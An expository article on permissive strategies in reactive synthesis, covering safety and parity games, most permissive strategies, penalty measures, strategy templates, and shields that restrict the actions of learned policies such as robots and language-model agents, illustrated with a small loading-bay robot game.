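# Permissive strategies as a way to keep several acceptable actions open in deployed AI systems, and where they fail for learned policies

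## What is a permissive strategy, and why keep several actions open?

A permissive strategy gives a controller a set of allowed actions at each step, whereas an ordinary control program prescribes exactly one. The controller can take any action in the set and still guarantee what its designers required. The idea belongs to reactive synthesis, the part of computer science that computes controllers from formal requirements, and control engineering has an older, related idea. Researchers now also use such sets to limit which actions trained systems, such as neural networks and language-model agents, may choose.

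### Controllers as players in a game

A reactive system, such as a communication protocol or a robot controller, keeps exchanging inputs and outputs with its surroundings instead of computing one answer and stopping. Reactive synthesis grew out of a problem posed by the logician Alonzo Church in 1957, which was to construct such systems automatically from a logical description of correct behaviour, the *specification*. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* illustrates the problem with an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared communication bus. The arbiter must never grant the bus to both clients at once, and it must eventually grant every request. Two circuits in the paper satisfy this specification. One has five states and records which clients have requested the bus, while the other ignores requests and gives the bus to each client in turn. A tool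 that returns a single correct controller will return one of these or some other circuit, although the specification gives no reason to prefer it.

Synthesis algorithms treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, which stands for everything the controller does not decide, such as wind, other vehicles and the timing of requests. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, the controller must succeed whatever happens, and no assumptions are needed about what is likely. The two players move along a *game graph*, a finite graph of states in which each state belongs to the player who chooses the next one. The graph below is small enough to solve by hand. A can represent a loading bay, B a corridor, C a one-way ramp, E a crossing with other traffic and X a collision.

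| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | controller | A (wait), B, E |
| B | controller | A, C |
| C | controller | X |
| E | environment | A, X |
| X (bad) | nobody | X |

A *strategy* for the controller assigns a set of allowed actions to each history of play. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, write it as a function $\xi : S^* \to 2^{Act}$, from finite sequences of states to sets of actions. A strategy is winning if every play it allows meets the objective and it always leaves the controller at least one allowed action.

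A *memoryless* strategy depends only on the current state. "At A, wait or go to B; at B, return to A" is memoryless. "Go to B at most three times, then wait at A forever" is not, because the controller has to count its visits to B. Some requirements need memory. For example, a car's controller cannot respect a limit on acceleration if it stores only the present position, since acceleration depends on three successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that the controller must store the present position and the previous one; the third is the position the car is about to move to.

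The objective itself can be of two basic kinds, which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined formally. A *safety objective* requires that something bad never happens. If a play violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. The arbiter's ban on double grants is an example. A *liveness objective* requires that something good eventually happens, and there no finite stretch of play is ever beyond repair: a client that has waited a thousand cycles may still get the bus in the next one. For a set $P$ of acceptable infinite plays, with $\alpha$ for a finite play and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation, the definitions are:

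- Safety: every infinite play outside $P$ has a finite beginning $\alpha$ such that $\alpha\beta \notin P$ for every $\beta$.
- Liveness: for every $\alpha$ there is some $\beta$ such that $\alpha\beta \in P$.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every objective is the intersection of a safety objective and a liveness objective. The arbiter's specification has both parts. In the five-state game, "never reach X" is a safety objective. "Visit B again and again" would be a liveness objective. A controller that waited at A forever would violate it, even though no single wait does any harm.

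Something still has to pick one action from the allowed set, and in much current work this is a *learned policy*, a rule for choosing actions that comes from training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, uses the example of a drone that learns to deliver packages from rewards, by trial and error. This training doesn't guarantee that the drone will never fly into a building, so engineers may add a shield, a component that limits or replaces the policy's actions at runtime. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a language-model agent that books business trips by calling software tools. This agent is also a learned policy, but it chooses actions based on a record of text and tool results rather than a position on a grid.

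### Where the wish for more actions came from

Control engineers wanted the largest possible set of behaviours well before anyone in reactive synthesis named the idea. Supervisory control theory, which dates from the early 1980s, deals with systems that change by discrete events, such as a part arriving at a machine. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, but not others, such as a breakdown or the loss of a data packet. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that permissiveness was part of the theory from the start because a supervisor that disables everything it can will often satisfy the specification trivially, by letting almost nothing happen. The founders therefore required the supervised behaviour to be as rich as the specification permits.

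This setting has a single most permissive behaviour because acceptable behaviours can be combined. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham call a set of event sequences controllable if no event that the supervisor cannot prevent leads out of it. They show that the union of controllable sets is also controllable, so the union of all controllable sets that respect the specification is the largest such set. Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each one-way door admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door but one. The animals must never share a room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to where they started. Shutting both animals in their starting rooms would meet these requirements, but the most permissive supervisor lets either animal move first. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor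 confines the mouse and lets the cat roam; if the mouse leaves first, it confines the cat.

Maximal permissiveness is still a standard objective in supervisory control. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) lists it alongside safety, the restriction to controllable events and the requirement that the system can always go on to complete a task. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019) observe in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* that most supervisory control concerns finite sequences of events, where the supervisor enforces safety and preserves whatever liveness the system already has. Reactive synthesis instead has to enforce liveness itself, over infinite plays. A most permissive solution may not exist in that setting, so researchers commonly settle for any correct controller.

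In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) pursued the older aim in this setting by comparing strategies according to the behaviours they allow. One strategy *subsumes* another if it allows every play that the other allows, from every state where the other wins. A *most permissive strategy* is a winning strategy that subsumes all winning strategies. Some games have none, so Bernet and colleagues defined a *permissive* strategy more weakly, as a winning strategy that subsumes every memoryless winning strategy. In a safety game, a most permissive strategy exists and is memoryless, so strategies of both kinds allow the same behaviours. Many later authors use "permissive" more loosely, for any winning strategy that may allow several actions at once.

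Bernet and colleagues wanted more behaviours for two practical reasons. One was to tolerate transient errors, which are faults that take some choices away from the controller for a limited time. Suppose the parking brake at A fails for ten minutes, so the robot cannot stand still. A controller that may only wait at A has no acceptable move left, but one that may also go to B can shuttle between A and B until the brake works again.

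Their other reason was modular design. An engineer may later want to refine a controller by adding a requirement that nobody had in mind when the synthesis ran, which is impossible if the controller has already excluded the necessary behaviours. If the building's owner decides that the robot should patrol the corridor once an hour, an engineer can add that rule to the existing permissive controller, but would have to run the synthesis again if the controller always waits at A.

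A case study in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives an example of this second use. A robot moves through a hallway with puddles, and at runtime it chooses among the allowed actions to reduce mechanical wear. The model has 19,248 states and 65,008 state-action pairs. Maximising permissiveness in all grid locations usually reduced wear more than maximising it around the first puddle, but it did slightly worse at one of the thresholds in the experiment, so allowing more actions in total does not guarantee a more useful set.

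### Solving the five-state game

Bernet and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the most permissive strategy for a safety objective by removing states. It starts with the set $W$ of all states that are not themselves bad. It removes a controller state from $W$ if all its successors lie outside $W$, and an environment state if at least one does. It repeats this until neither rule applies. The rules differ because the controller needs only one good successor at its own states, but must allow for the worst successor at environment states.

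Applied to the example, with X as the bad state, the procedure runs like this:

1. At the start, $W$ = {A, B, C, E}.
2. C belongs to the controller and its only successor is X. Remove C.
3. E belongs to the environment and one of its successors is X. Remove E.
4. A still has A and B as successors inside $W$, and B still has A. Neither rule applies, and the procedure stops with $W$ = {A, B}.

The final $W$ is the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can still guarantee the objective. The strategy allows every move that stays inside it: $\sigma(v) = \{v' \in W : v \to v'\}$. So the controller can wait or go to B when it is at A, and must return to A when it is at B.

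No winning strategy can allow more than this. The next move from C ends in X, and the environment may choose X from E, so any strategy that allows a move into C or E allows a losing play. There is also no reason to allow less, since every play that stays within A and B avoids X. Starting from A, the strategy allows 144 different plays of ten moves, while the controller that always waits allows only one. The time needed to compute the strategy grows linearly with the size of the graph, and according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current shielding methods can handle models with billions of states.

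The move from B to C has to be banned, even though C is not a bad state, because B is the last point at which the controller can prevent the collision. A robot on the ramp has not hit anything, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would raise no alarm there. But the ramp has one exit, and by the time the alarm sounded the controller would have no choice left. The review article separates *unsafe* states, where the violation has occurred, from *dangerous* ones, from which the environment can force it. In one cell of its drone example, both available moves, north and east, let the wind carry the drone into a building, so a shield has to keep the drone out of that cell. Cano and colleagues make the same point with a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed.

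E is excluded for a different reason. The game contains no probabilities, so a single possible path from E to X counts as much as a certain one, even though a robot that enters the crossing may well come back to A unharmed, perhaps nearly always.

### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

The procedure proves a theorem about a graph. Applying that theorem to a robot or a software agent requires assuming that the actions form a finite list and that the model and the specification are correct.

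The removal rules check the successors of each state one by one, so the successors must be listable. The drone in the review article has at most four moves, one for each compass direction, but a real drone can set its motors to any value within a range. The agent that Anand and colleagues study fills in the arguments of its tool calls with strings of text, and the possible strings can't be put in a finite list.

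The model must include every move the environment can make, because one missing edge can make the result wrong. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and a robot trying to return from B to A sometimes slides onto the ramp at C. If the graph includes that possibility, B has no safe move, so the procedure removes B and waiting is the only action left at A. An engineer who overlooked the slippery floor would still get the larger set of actions, including going to B, with a proof that is valid only for the incomplete model. The controller also has to know which state it is in. Wonham and colleagues note that when a supervisor sees only some of the events, a unique most permissive solution may not exist even in their setting.

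Unlike the other assumptions, the one about the specification cannot be settled by measuring the robot or its surroundings. The procedure protects only against what somebody wrote down as bad, which in the example is only X. If the people who work at the loading bay object to a robot standing there all day, their objection does not change the allowed set. Ramadge and Wonham said openly that they took the desired behaviour as given and left aside the practical problem of obtaining it. Anand and colleagues address that problem by using language models to translate a company's written manual into formal rules, then checking the rules against sample runs. They write that agreement on the samples is some evidence that the rules match the manual, but does not prove that the rules capture every requirement.

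### Fallback and human override

At A the controller has one action more than it strictly needs, and there are two different things one might do with it.

A *fallback* is the action or controller that takes over when the intended action is blocked or unavailable. For example, if the learned policy picks "go to B" but the corridor door is stuck, the robot waits at A instead. This happens without human involvement, so the system must have another acceptable action at that moment. At B, the only acceptable action is to return to A. If something blocks the way back, the robot has no fallback, even if it had several acceptable actions one step earlier.

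*Human override* means that a person chooses, replaces or stops the system's action while the system is running. An operator who sees a cleaner in the corridor may order the robot to stay at A, even though the door is open and the specification permits the trip. The operator's reason for rejecting an available action may not appear in the specification. Operators may also want an action outside the allowed set, such as the crossing at E on a day when there is plainly no traffic, and the spare actions do not help in that case.

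*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot design that goes through a fixed order of fallbacks before asking a person for help. When no admissible action remains, the robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers have verified in advance. If that fails, it backs up to the most recent state that still had an admissible action, and after that it searches for a new plan among more candidates. It asks a person to take over by remote control only after these steps. This operator takes over at the robot's request once it has run out of options, whereas the operator who saw the cleaner stepped in unasked while the robot still had two. The design also counts how often the robot reaches each step, on the ground that a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

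## Does a most permissive strategy always exist?

The robot in the loading-bay game only has to avoid X, so its most permissive strategy is to stay within A and B. Suppose the building's owner adds that the robot must eventually settle at A. It may then visit the corridor B any finite number of times. No strategy is most permissive under this rule, because one that always allows another visit also allows endless visits, and one that limits the number of visits excludes some acceptable plays.

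Bernet and colleagues use this two-state graph as an example and prove more generally that a most permissive strategy exists only in games that are essentially safety games.

### Parity games

Their proof concerns *parity games*. Each state of the game graph has a natural number called its *priority*, and the controller wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Formally, $\liminf_{i \to \infty} \Omega(v_i)$ must be even, where $\Omega(v_i)$ is the priority of the $i$-th state in the play. No finite beginning of a play therefore affects who wins it.

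Two objectives on the states A and B will serve as examples:

| Game | Priority of A | Priority of B | The robot wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | 2 | 1 | its visits to B stop |
| Patrol | 1 | 0 | its visits to B never stop |

In the settling game, a robot that returns to B infinitely often loses because priority 1 keeps recurring. If it ends up waiting at A, it wins because only priority 2 recurs.

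Researchers use parity games because they are general but have simple solutions. They can encode every objective that a finite automaton can check, including the requirement that the arbiter grant every request. Wherever the controller can win a parity game, it can win with a memoryless strategy.

### Why only safety games have one

Let $W$ be the winning region. Every controller state in $W$ has at least one move that stays in $W$, and all moves from environment states in $W$ stay in $W$.

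If every infinite play inside $W$ wins, then "stay in $W$" is a winning strategy, and no winning strategy allows more. Giving the states in $W$ priority 0 and all others priority 1 then turns the game into a safety game with the same most permissive strategy.

Otherwise, some infinite play $P$ inside $W$ loses. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any winning strategy $\sigma$ and any finite beginning $u$ of $P$.
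2. Define a new strategy $\sigma_u$ that moves along $u$ for as long as the play follows it. When the play leaves $u$ or reaches its end, $\sigma_u$ switches to $\sigma$, as if the play had just started.
3. The strategy $\sigma_u$ wins, because every play eventually follows $\sigma$ from a state in $W$, and what happened before has no effect on the outcome.
4. A most permissive strategy would have to include $\sigma_u$ for every $u$, so it would allow every finite beginning of $P$.
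5. A strategy permits or forbids one move at a time. If it allows every finite beginning of $P$, it allows $P$ itself, which loses. So no winning strategy includes all the others.

In the settling game, $P$ is the play that alternates between A and B forever. Its finite beginnings make one visit to B acceptable, then two, then three. The table gives the number of different ten-move plays that start at A when a strategy limits the number of visits to B.

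| Limit on visits to B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays of ten moves | 1 | 11 | 47 | 103 | 138 | 144 | 144 |

The strategy with a limit of five wins and the one with no limit does not, even though both give the same 144 plays and first differ at the eleventh move.

Whether a most permissive strategy exists depends on the graph as well as the objective. If the robot's brake fails permanently, it can't wait at A and must alternate between A and B. Every play then visits B infinitely often, so the patrol game has a most permissive strategy even though it has a liveness objective.

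Merging winning strategies can produce a strategy that loses, unlike merging acceptable behaviours in supervisory control. Bernet and colleagues show this with a three-state parity game. States L and R have priority 2, and state M has priority 1. The controller can move from L to M or R, from M to R, and from R to L or back to R. One memoryless winning strategy blocks only the move from L to M, so the play never enters M. Another blocks only the move from R to L, so the play passes through M at most once. A controller allowed the moves of both strategies could cycle through L, M and R forever and lose.

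### A most permissive strategy that needs the past

For safety objectives the existence theorem is good news, but the allowed set may depend on more than the present state, as it does under a limit on acceleration. Cano and colleagues express such limits as differences between successive positions $s_t$. With a time step of one, speed is $s_t - s_{t-1}$ and acceleration is $s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}$. In general, the difference of order $k$ is

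$$\partial_t^k = \sum_{i=0}^{k} (-1)^i \binom{k}{i} s_{t-i},$$

which involves $k+1$ positions.

Imagine a car at position 7 on a straight road, with a wall at position 10. It can change its speed by at most one unit per step, and nothing else affects its motion.

| Previous position | Speed | Next positions from which the car can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 7, 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 |
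| 4 | 3 | none |

The car is in the same place in every row, but it has three acceptable moves in the first and none in the last. If it arrives at speed 2 and moves on to 9, it is still going at speed 2, can only slow to 1, and hits the wall.

Cano and colleagues find the most permissive strategy by replacing positions with short histories of positions, which gives an ordinary safety game. For a limit of order $k$, storing the last $k$ positions is always enough. An acceleration limit, for example, requires two. For every $k \geq 2$, they also construct a game in which $k-1$ positions are too few. In that game, the environment picks 0 or 1, the play passes through a corridor of $k-1$ cells, and the controller must then reproduce the choice. A controller that stores only the last $k-1$ positions has the same history in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong.

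The worst-case time to compute the strategy grows exponentially with $k$, in proportion to $|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|$ for $|S|$ positions and $|A|$ actions. A variant of the algorithm handles the limits in increasing order and discards histories that already break a lower one. On one benchmark, a vehicle on a grid of about 470 by 120 cells, this removed about 89% of the candidates and cut the time from 48.1 to 19.1 seconds. On another, the lower limits removed no candidates, and the variant took 3.9 seconds instead of 3.7.

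### Including every memoryless strategy

Bernet and colleagues prove that every parity game has a finite-memory strategy that is permissive in their weaker sense, meaning that it has to cover only the memoryless winning strategies.

The construction relies on a limit that every memoryless winning strategy obeys. Suppose $n_p$ states have a given odd priority $p$. If a play visits these states $n_p + 1$ times without passing through a smaller priority in between, it visits one of them twice. A memoryless strategy that allows this loop once allows it forever, and since the smallest priority on the loop is odd, the controller would lose. So a memoryless winning strategy allows at most $n_p$ such visits, and a controller can enforce the same limit by counting.

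The counter has one digit $m_p$ for each odd priority $p$, running from 0 to $n_p$, with the smallest priority as the leading digit. It changes whenever the play leaves a state:

- If the state's priority is even, all digits for larger priorities go back to 0.
- If its priority $p$ is odd, digit $m_p$ goes up by one and all digits for larger priorities go back to 0.
- If $m_p$ is already at $n_p$, the increase carries over to the digit for $p-2$, as on a car's mileage counter. If there is no digit left to carry to, the counter overflows for good.

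Bernet and colleagues then pair every state with every counter value and treat overflow as the bad event. The result is a safety game, so removing the losing states, as in the five-state game, gives its most permissive strategy. This strategy wins the original parity game because any play without an overflow satisfies the parity condition. It also includes every memoryless winning strategy, because those strategies never cause an overflow.

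In the settling game, B is the only state with an odd priority, so the counter has one digit, which can be 0 or 1. Leaving A does not change this digit.

| State, counter | Possible next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | (A, 0) or (B, 0) | both allowed |
| B, 0 | (A, 1) | allowed |
| A, 1 | (A, 1) or (B, 1) | only (A, 1) allowed |
| B, 1 | overflow | removed |

Starting at A, the robot can stay there forever or go to B once at any time, after which it must return to A and stay there. The only memoryless winning strategy never goes from A to B, so this strategy includes that behavior and adds one optional trip to B. A strategy with a counter that runs to five would allow five trips and would also be permissive.

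The result is worse for the patrol game. Each move from A, including waiting, now adds one to the counter, and leaving B resets it. If the robot waits at A, it reaches the pair (A, 1), from which every move overflows the counter, so the procedure removes that pair. The robot must then go to B whenever it is at A, and the "permissive" strategy has a single action in each state. If the corridor door sticks for ten minutes, the robot has no other allowed action, although waiting ten minutes would not violate the specification. So a permissive strategy in the 2002 sense need not provide the tolerance of transient errors that Bernet and colleagues wanted it for. A counter that runs to five would allow four waits in a row.

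The safety game can be very large. With three odd priorities and ten states with each, the counter has $11^3 = 1{,}331$ values, and the game needs a copy of every state for each value. But a lower counter value is never worse for the controller, so the algorithm only has to store the highest value at which the controller can still win from each state. In the settling game, that value is 1 for A and 0 for B. For $n$ states and $d$ different priorities, the algorithm takes $O(n^{d/2+1})$ time and $O(nd \log n)$ space, which in 2002 matched the best known bounds for just finding the winning region.

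Bernet and colleagues asked whether a smaller memory would suffice, because a memory of polynomial size would have given a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, then an open problem. Since 2017, researchers have found several quasi-polynomial algorithms, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. These algorithms all rely, explicitly or implicitly, on an automaton that separates plays won by one player from plays won by the other. *Universal trees grow inside separating automata* proves a quasi-polynomial lower bound on the size of such automata, so these techniques cannot give a polynomial-time algorithm. The counter also separates plays in this way, so a polynomial-size replacement that worked for all games of a given size would violate the bound.

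### Scoring strategies by what they block

Another way to get a best strategy is to give each strategy a number. In *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009) study games in which the controller has to reach a goal state. Every move has a weight, which is added to the controller's penalty each time it blocks that move. A strategy's penalty is the total along its worst play, and a strategy is best if no other has a lower penalty. A best strategy always exists, it can be memoryless, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

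In one example from Bouyer and colleagues, the controller starts at a state *a* with moves to *b*, *c* and *d*. If it allows only *d*, it incurs a penalty of 5 for blocking *b*, 1 for blocking *c*, and 2 for a move it must block later, a total of 8. If it also allows *b*, it incurs 1 for blocking *c* and at worst 6 at *b*, a total of 7, so the more open choice at *a* is also the better one here. The move to *c* leads back to *a*, and the controller could leave it open for a while, though not forever. Doing so allows more plays, but the best total is still 7. As they point out, a lower penalty does not always mean a larger set of plays, because cutting off a branch early can avoid large penalties later.

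Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) extended the approach to parity objectives in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*. Because plays now go on forever, they measure a strategy by its average penalty per step in the limit, again taking the worst play. They prove that a strategy with the lowest average always exists. Deciding whether some strategy stays below a given average is in NP ∩ coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Their algorithm runs in time $O(|Q|^{d+3} \cdot |E| \cdot W)$ for $|Q|$ states, $|E|$ edges, $d$ priorities and largest weight $W$.

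However, the best strategy under this measure may need infinite memory, as in the patrol game. Suppose each blocked move carries a penalty of 1. If the robot may wait at most $k$ times in a row before going to B, its worst play has one blocked move in every $k+2$ steps. The average penalty is 1/2 with no waiting, 1/10 with eight waits and 1/100 with 98, so raising the limit always lowers the penalty. The optimum of 0 requires a limit that keeps growing after each patrol. That strategy visits B infinitely often, as the specification requires, but the gaps between visits can grow without bound, so the building's owner would probably prefer a fixed limit despite its higher penalty.

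In the settling game, the measure is the same for every limit. Once the robot has used up its visits, the strategy has to block the move to B at every step, so the average is 1 whether the limit was zero, one or a thousand. No winning strategy has a lower average, because if the move to B kept becoming available, the robot could take it each time and never settle.

Penalties are still used, including in games with probabilities. *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, by Goeminne and Monmege, applies the 2009 version to games with more than two players.

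### Choosing a bound

In some games even the guarantee about memoryless strategies is empty, because no memoryless strategy wins. In a *Muller game*, the winner depends on exactly which set of states recurs forever. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2014) gives an example with states 0, 1 and 2. At 1 the controller chooses between 0 and 2. At 0 and 2 the environment either stays or returns to 1. The controller loses if the states that recur forever are exactly {0, 1} or exactly {1, 2}. It can win by alternating between 0 and 2, but a memoryless strategy must make the same choice every time it reaches 1, so the environment can defeat it by always returning to 1.

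Neider and colleagues therefore limit how far the opponent can get. The *score* of a set is the number of times the play has visited all of its states since it last left the set. Earlier work had shown that the winning player can always keep the score of every losing set at two or below, but not always at one or below. So Neider and colleagues call a winning strategy permissive if it includes every strategy that keeps these scores at two or below. In the example, a strategy that respects the limit must move to state 2 once the play has returned from state 0. A permissive strategy may allow further trips to state 0, but only finitely many in a row. To compute a permissive strategy for a game with $n$ states, they solve a safety game with at most $(n!)^3$ states, which is 216 for $n = 3$ and 1,728,000 for $n = 5$.

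Their more general construction lets the designer choose the limit. It starts from a set of acceptable finite histories. Any play that stays in the set forever must win, and the controller must always be able to stay in it. The construction then produces a strategy that includes every way of staying in the set. For example, in games where the controller must answer requests, such as the arbiter's, a designer can fix a maximum waiting time and get the most general strategy that respects it. In a game with ten states and two kinds of request, a controller that can win can answer every request within 160 steps. But the arbiter's specification requires only that every request eventually gets an answer, so a controller that took 161 steps would also satisfy it.

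Under a safety objective, there is a single set of all acceptable actions, provided that the controller stores enough of the past. Under a liveness objective, there is no unique set, except in the special graphs where staying in $W$ is enough to win. Someone has to decide how many detours or how much waiting to allow, and the allowed set depends on that decision. A strategy template can require that the move from A to B be used only finitely often without fixing a number, but a robot at A still has to decide whether this visit to B will be its last.

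## How are allowed actions enforced around a learned policy?

A shield can apply the allowed set to a learned policy in two ways. A *pre-shield* acts before the policy chooses, by offering it the allowed actions and no others. A *post-shield* acts after the choice, and either passes the chosen action on or replaces it with an allowed one. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, writes both as functions of the history $h$ of observations and actions so far:

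- Pre-shield: $h \mapsto$ a set of actions.
- Post-shield: $(h, a) \mapsto$ a single action, where $a$ is the policy's choice.

Suppose a robot is at loading bay A, and its policy ranks going to crossing E first, going to corridor B second and waiting last. A pre-shield that blocks E gives the policy only "wait" and "go to B", so the policy picks B. A post-shield receives only "go to E" and has to choose a substitute itself. It may well make the robot wait, because the policy's output doesn't include the ranking that put B second.

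A pre-shield therefore makes better use of what the policy has learned, but it needs a policy that can choose from a shortened list. A neural network that scores every action can do this, because the system can take the best-scoring allowed action. A controller that outputs only one command needs a post-shield. Some papers use "pre-shield" and "post-shield" for shielding during training and at deployment. Here the terms refer only to whether the shield acts before or after the policy chooses.

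### The least interfering shield

A shield that replaces every action with "wait" is correct but makes the policy useless, while one that passes every action never interferes but lets the robot drive into the crossing.

Cano Córdoba compares shields by their *interference sets*. For a given policy, this set contains every history at which the policy might choose an action that the shield would block or replace. A shield is *minimally correct* if it guarantees the specification and, for every policy, its interference set is a subset of every other correct shield's.

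For a safety objective, the most permissive strategy gives exactly this shield. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the shield built from the most permissive strategy blocks action $a$ at state $s$, and another correct shield passes it.
2. The most permissive strategy allows every action that stays in the winning region, so $a$ must be able to lead out of it.
3. Take a policy that chooses $a$ at $s$. The other shield passes the action, and the play can leave the winning region.
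4. From there the environment can force a violation, whatever the shield does afterwards. So the other shield is not correct after all.

The theorem determines when a post-shield intervenes, but not which replacement action it chooses. At A, waiting and going to B count as equally good replacements for E because the definition gives every intervention the same weight, but for a delivery robot one may be much worse than the other.

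Under an earlier definition of minimal interference, whether a shield should have intervened depended on how the play turned out. A shield should not have stopped a robot that would have entered the crossing and come back unharmed. Cano Córdoba gives a small game with the same problem, in which a play leaves the winning region but happens never to reach a bad state. A shield cannot predict whether the environment will force a bad state, so under the newer definition, leaving the winning region is unacceptable even if no harm follows.

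For liveness requirements, there may be no least interfering shield. Suppose a system has two actions, *a* and *b*, and must choose *a* at least once. A policy might choose *b* forever, so a correct shield must eventually replace *b* with *a*, say at step 100. But another policy might have chosen *a* at step 101 without intervention, and a shield that waited longer would not have interfered with it. For every correct shield, there is another that waits longer, so none interferes least.

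### What the shield needs to know

A shield for a safety objective needs the complete game graph, but no probabilities or rewards. It also doesn't need the policy's weights or training data, because the theorem holds for every policy. So an engineer can retrain or replace the policy and keep the same shield.

In practice, sensor readings arrive late, so the shield may not know the current state. A car that receives a pedestrian's position one step late must allow for every place the pedestrian could have reached since. Cano Córdoba extends the theorem to this case by showing that the most permissive strategy for the game with delayed observations still gives the least interfering shield among those that work with the same delay. However, a game with delay is equivalent to an ordinary game with exponentially many states.

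### Rules on edges instead of a set of actions

In the patrol game, the allowed set depends on the longest wait the designer permits. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid setting this limit by using rules about long-run behavior. Their *strategy template* has three kinds of rule, each attached to edges of the game graph that the controller can choose.

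| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden edge | The controller never uses it. | A to E, and B to C |
| Finitely-often edge | The controller eventually stops using it. | A to B in the settling game |
| Live group | If the play keeps returning to a state where an edge of the group starts, the controller keeps using edges of the group. | A to B in the patrol game |

Let $S$ be the set of forbidden edges, $D$ the set of finitely-often edges and $\mathcal{H}$ the collection of live groups. Write $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$ for the states and edges that occur infinitely often in a play $\rho$, and $\mathrm{src}(H)$ for the states where the edges of $H$ start. A play follows the template if

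- no edge of $S$ occurs in $\rho$,
- $D \cap \mathrm{Inf}(\rho) = \emptyset$, and
- for every $H \in \mathcal{H}$, if $\mathrm{src}(H) \cap \mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \neq \emptyset$ then $H \cap \mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \neq \emptyset$.

For an objective such as the patrol, the algorithm finds the live groups by working outwards from the goal:

1. Start with the goal states.
2. Add every state from which all moves eventually lead into the set, whoever makes them.
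3. Find the remaining controller states that have a move into the set. These moves form one live group. Add the states to the set.
4. Repeat until the set covers the winning region.

If a lobby lay between A and B, the move from A to the lobby would form one live group and the move from the lobby to B another. A robot that keeps returning to A would then have to keep entering the lobby, and from there keep visiting B. For parity games, the algorithm combines the three kinds of rule while following a standard recursive method for solving the game. In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing a single strategy with that method.

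Under the 2002 construction, a stuck door left the robot with no allowed action. The patrol template avoids this by letting the robot wait at A for any finite time.

A template does not describe every winning strategy. Suppose the robot can go to its goal directly or take a lift that may or may not get it there. It could try the lift first and go directly only when the lift has failed. This strategy always reaches the goal again, but if the lift works every time, the robot never makes the direct move. A template that lists the direct move as a live group therefore excludes this strategy. Anand and colleagues use a similar example to show that their templates are not the most permissive possible.

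A controller can extract a strategy from a template in linear time. It deletes the forbidden edges and those that may be taken only finitely often, then cycles through the remaining edges at each state.

### Adding an objective or losing an action

Because the rules concern single edges or small groups of edges, an engineer can combine two templates by pooling their rules. The combined template works if it passes two local checks:

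- Every controller state has an edge that is neither forbidden nor finitely-often.
- Wherever a live group has an edge that starts at a state, at least one of its edges there is neither forbidden nor finitely-often.

A failed check is called a *conflict*. Templates for the settling and patrol games conflict at A, because one requires the robot to stop going to B and the other requires it to continue. No strategy can satisfy both objectives. In other cases the objectives are compatible and only the templates conflict. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases, so it adds the requirement that the play eventually avoids the conflicting states and recomputes all the templates.

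This repair can fail. In an example from the 2023 paper, one objective requires the play to eventually stop visiting a state *b*. The other requires the play either to keep returning to *b* or to eventually stay at a state *a*. From every state, the controller can satisfy both by going to *a* and staying there. But the template for the second objective keeps only the strategies that return to *b*, which conflict with the first objective. The algorithm then tries to keep the play away from *a*, the only state where the controller could succeed, and reports that the controller cannot win from any state.

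Anand and colleagues measured how often this matters by comparing a tool called PeSTel with GenZiel, an algorithm that always finds the full winning region for several parity objectives at once. They used games from an annual competition for synthesis tools. They split the original objective into parts in one set of about 200 games, and added random objectives in a larger set of more than 1,400.

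| Games | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | PeSTel faster in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split objectives, all at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% of games |
| Random objectives, all at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| Random objectives, one by one | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

In the first two rows, PeSTel is faster in most comparisons but slower on average, because it takes very long on a few games. In most of these games, the controller has no winning state when the objectives are combined. GenZiel detects this early, while PeSTel first solves most of the objectives separately. When objectives arrive one at a time, PeSTel reuses the old templates, while GenZiel has to start again.

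PeSTel never returned an incomplete winning region, although it exceeded the ten-second limit on one game when given all the random objectives at once and on two when given them one by one. So the failure in the example with *a* and *b* seems to be rare, at least for random objectives. But people often add objectives because the system did something they disliked, and such objectives may clash with the old ones more often than random ones do.

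The same rules handle broken actuators. If an action is permanently lost, the algorithm marks its edges as forbidden and repeats the two checks. If the checks fail, it solves the game again without those edges, so it finds a winning strategy whenever one still exists. If an action only fails sometimes, the controller uses it when it is available and otherwise takes another edge that is neither forbidden nor finitely-often. This works if every state has such an edge that cannot fail, and the faulty action repeatedly becomes available when the play returns to the state where the controller needs it.

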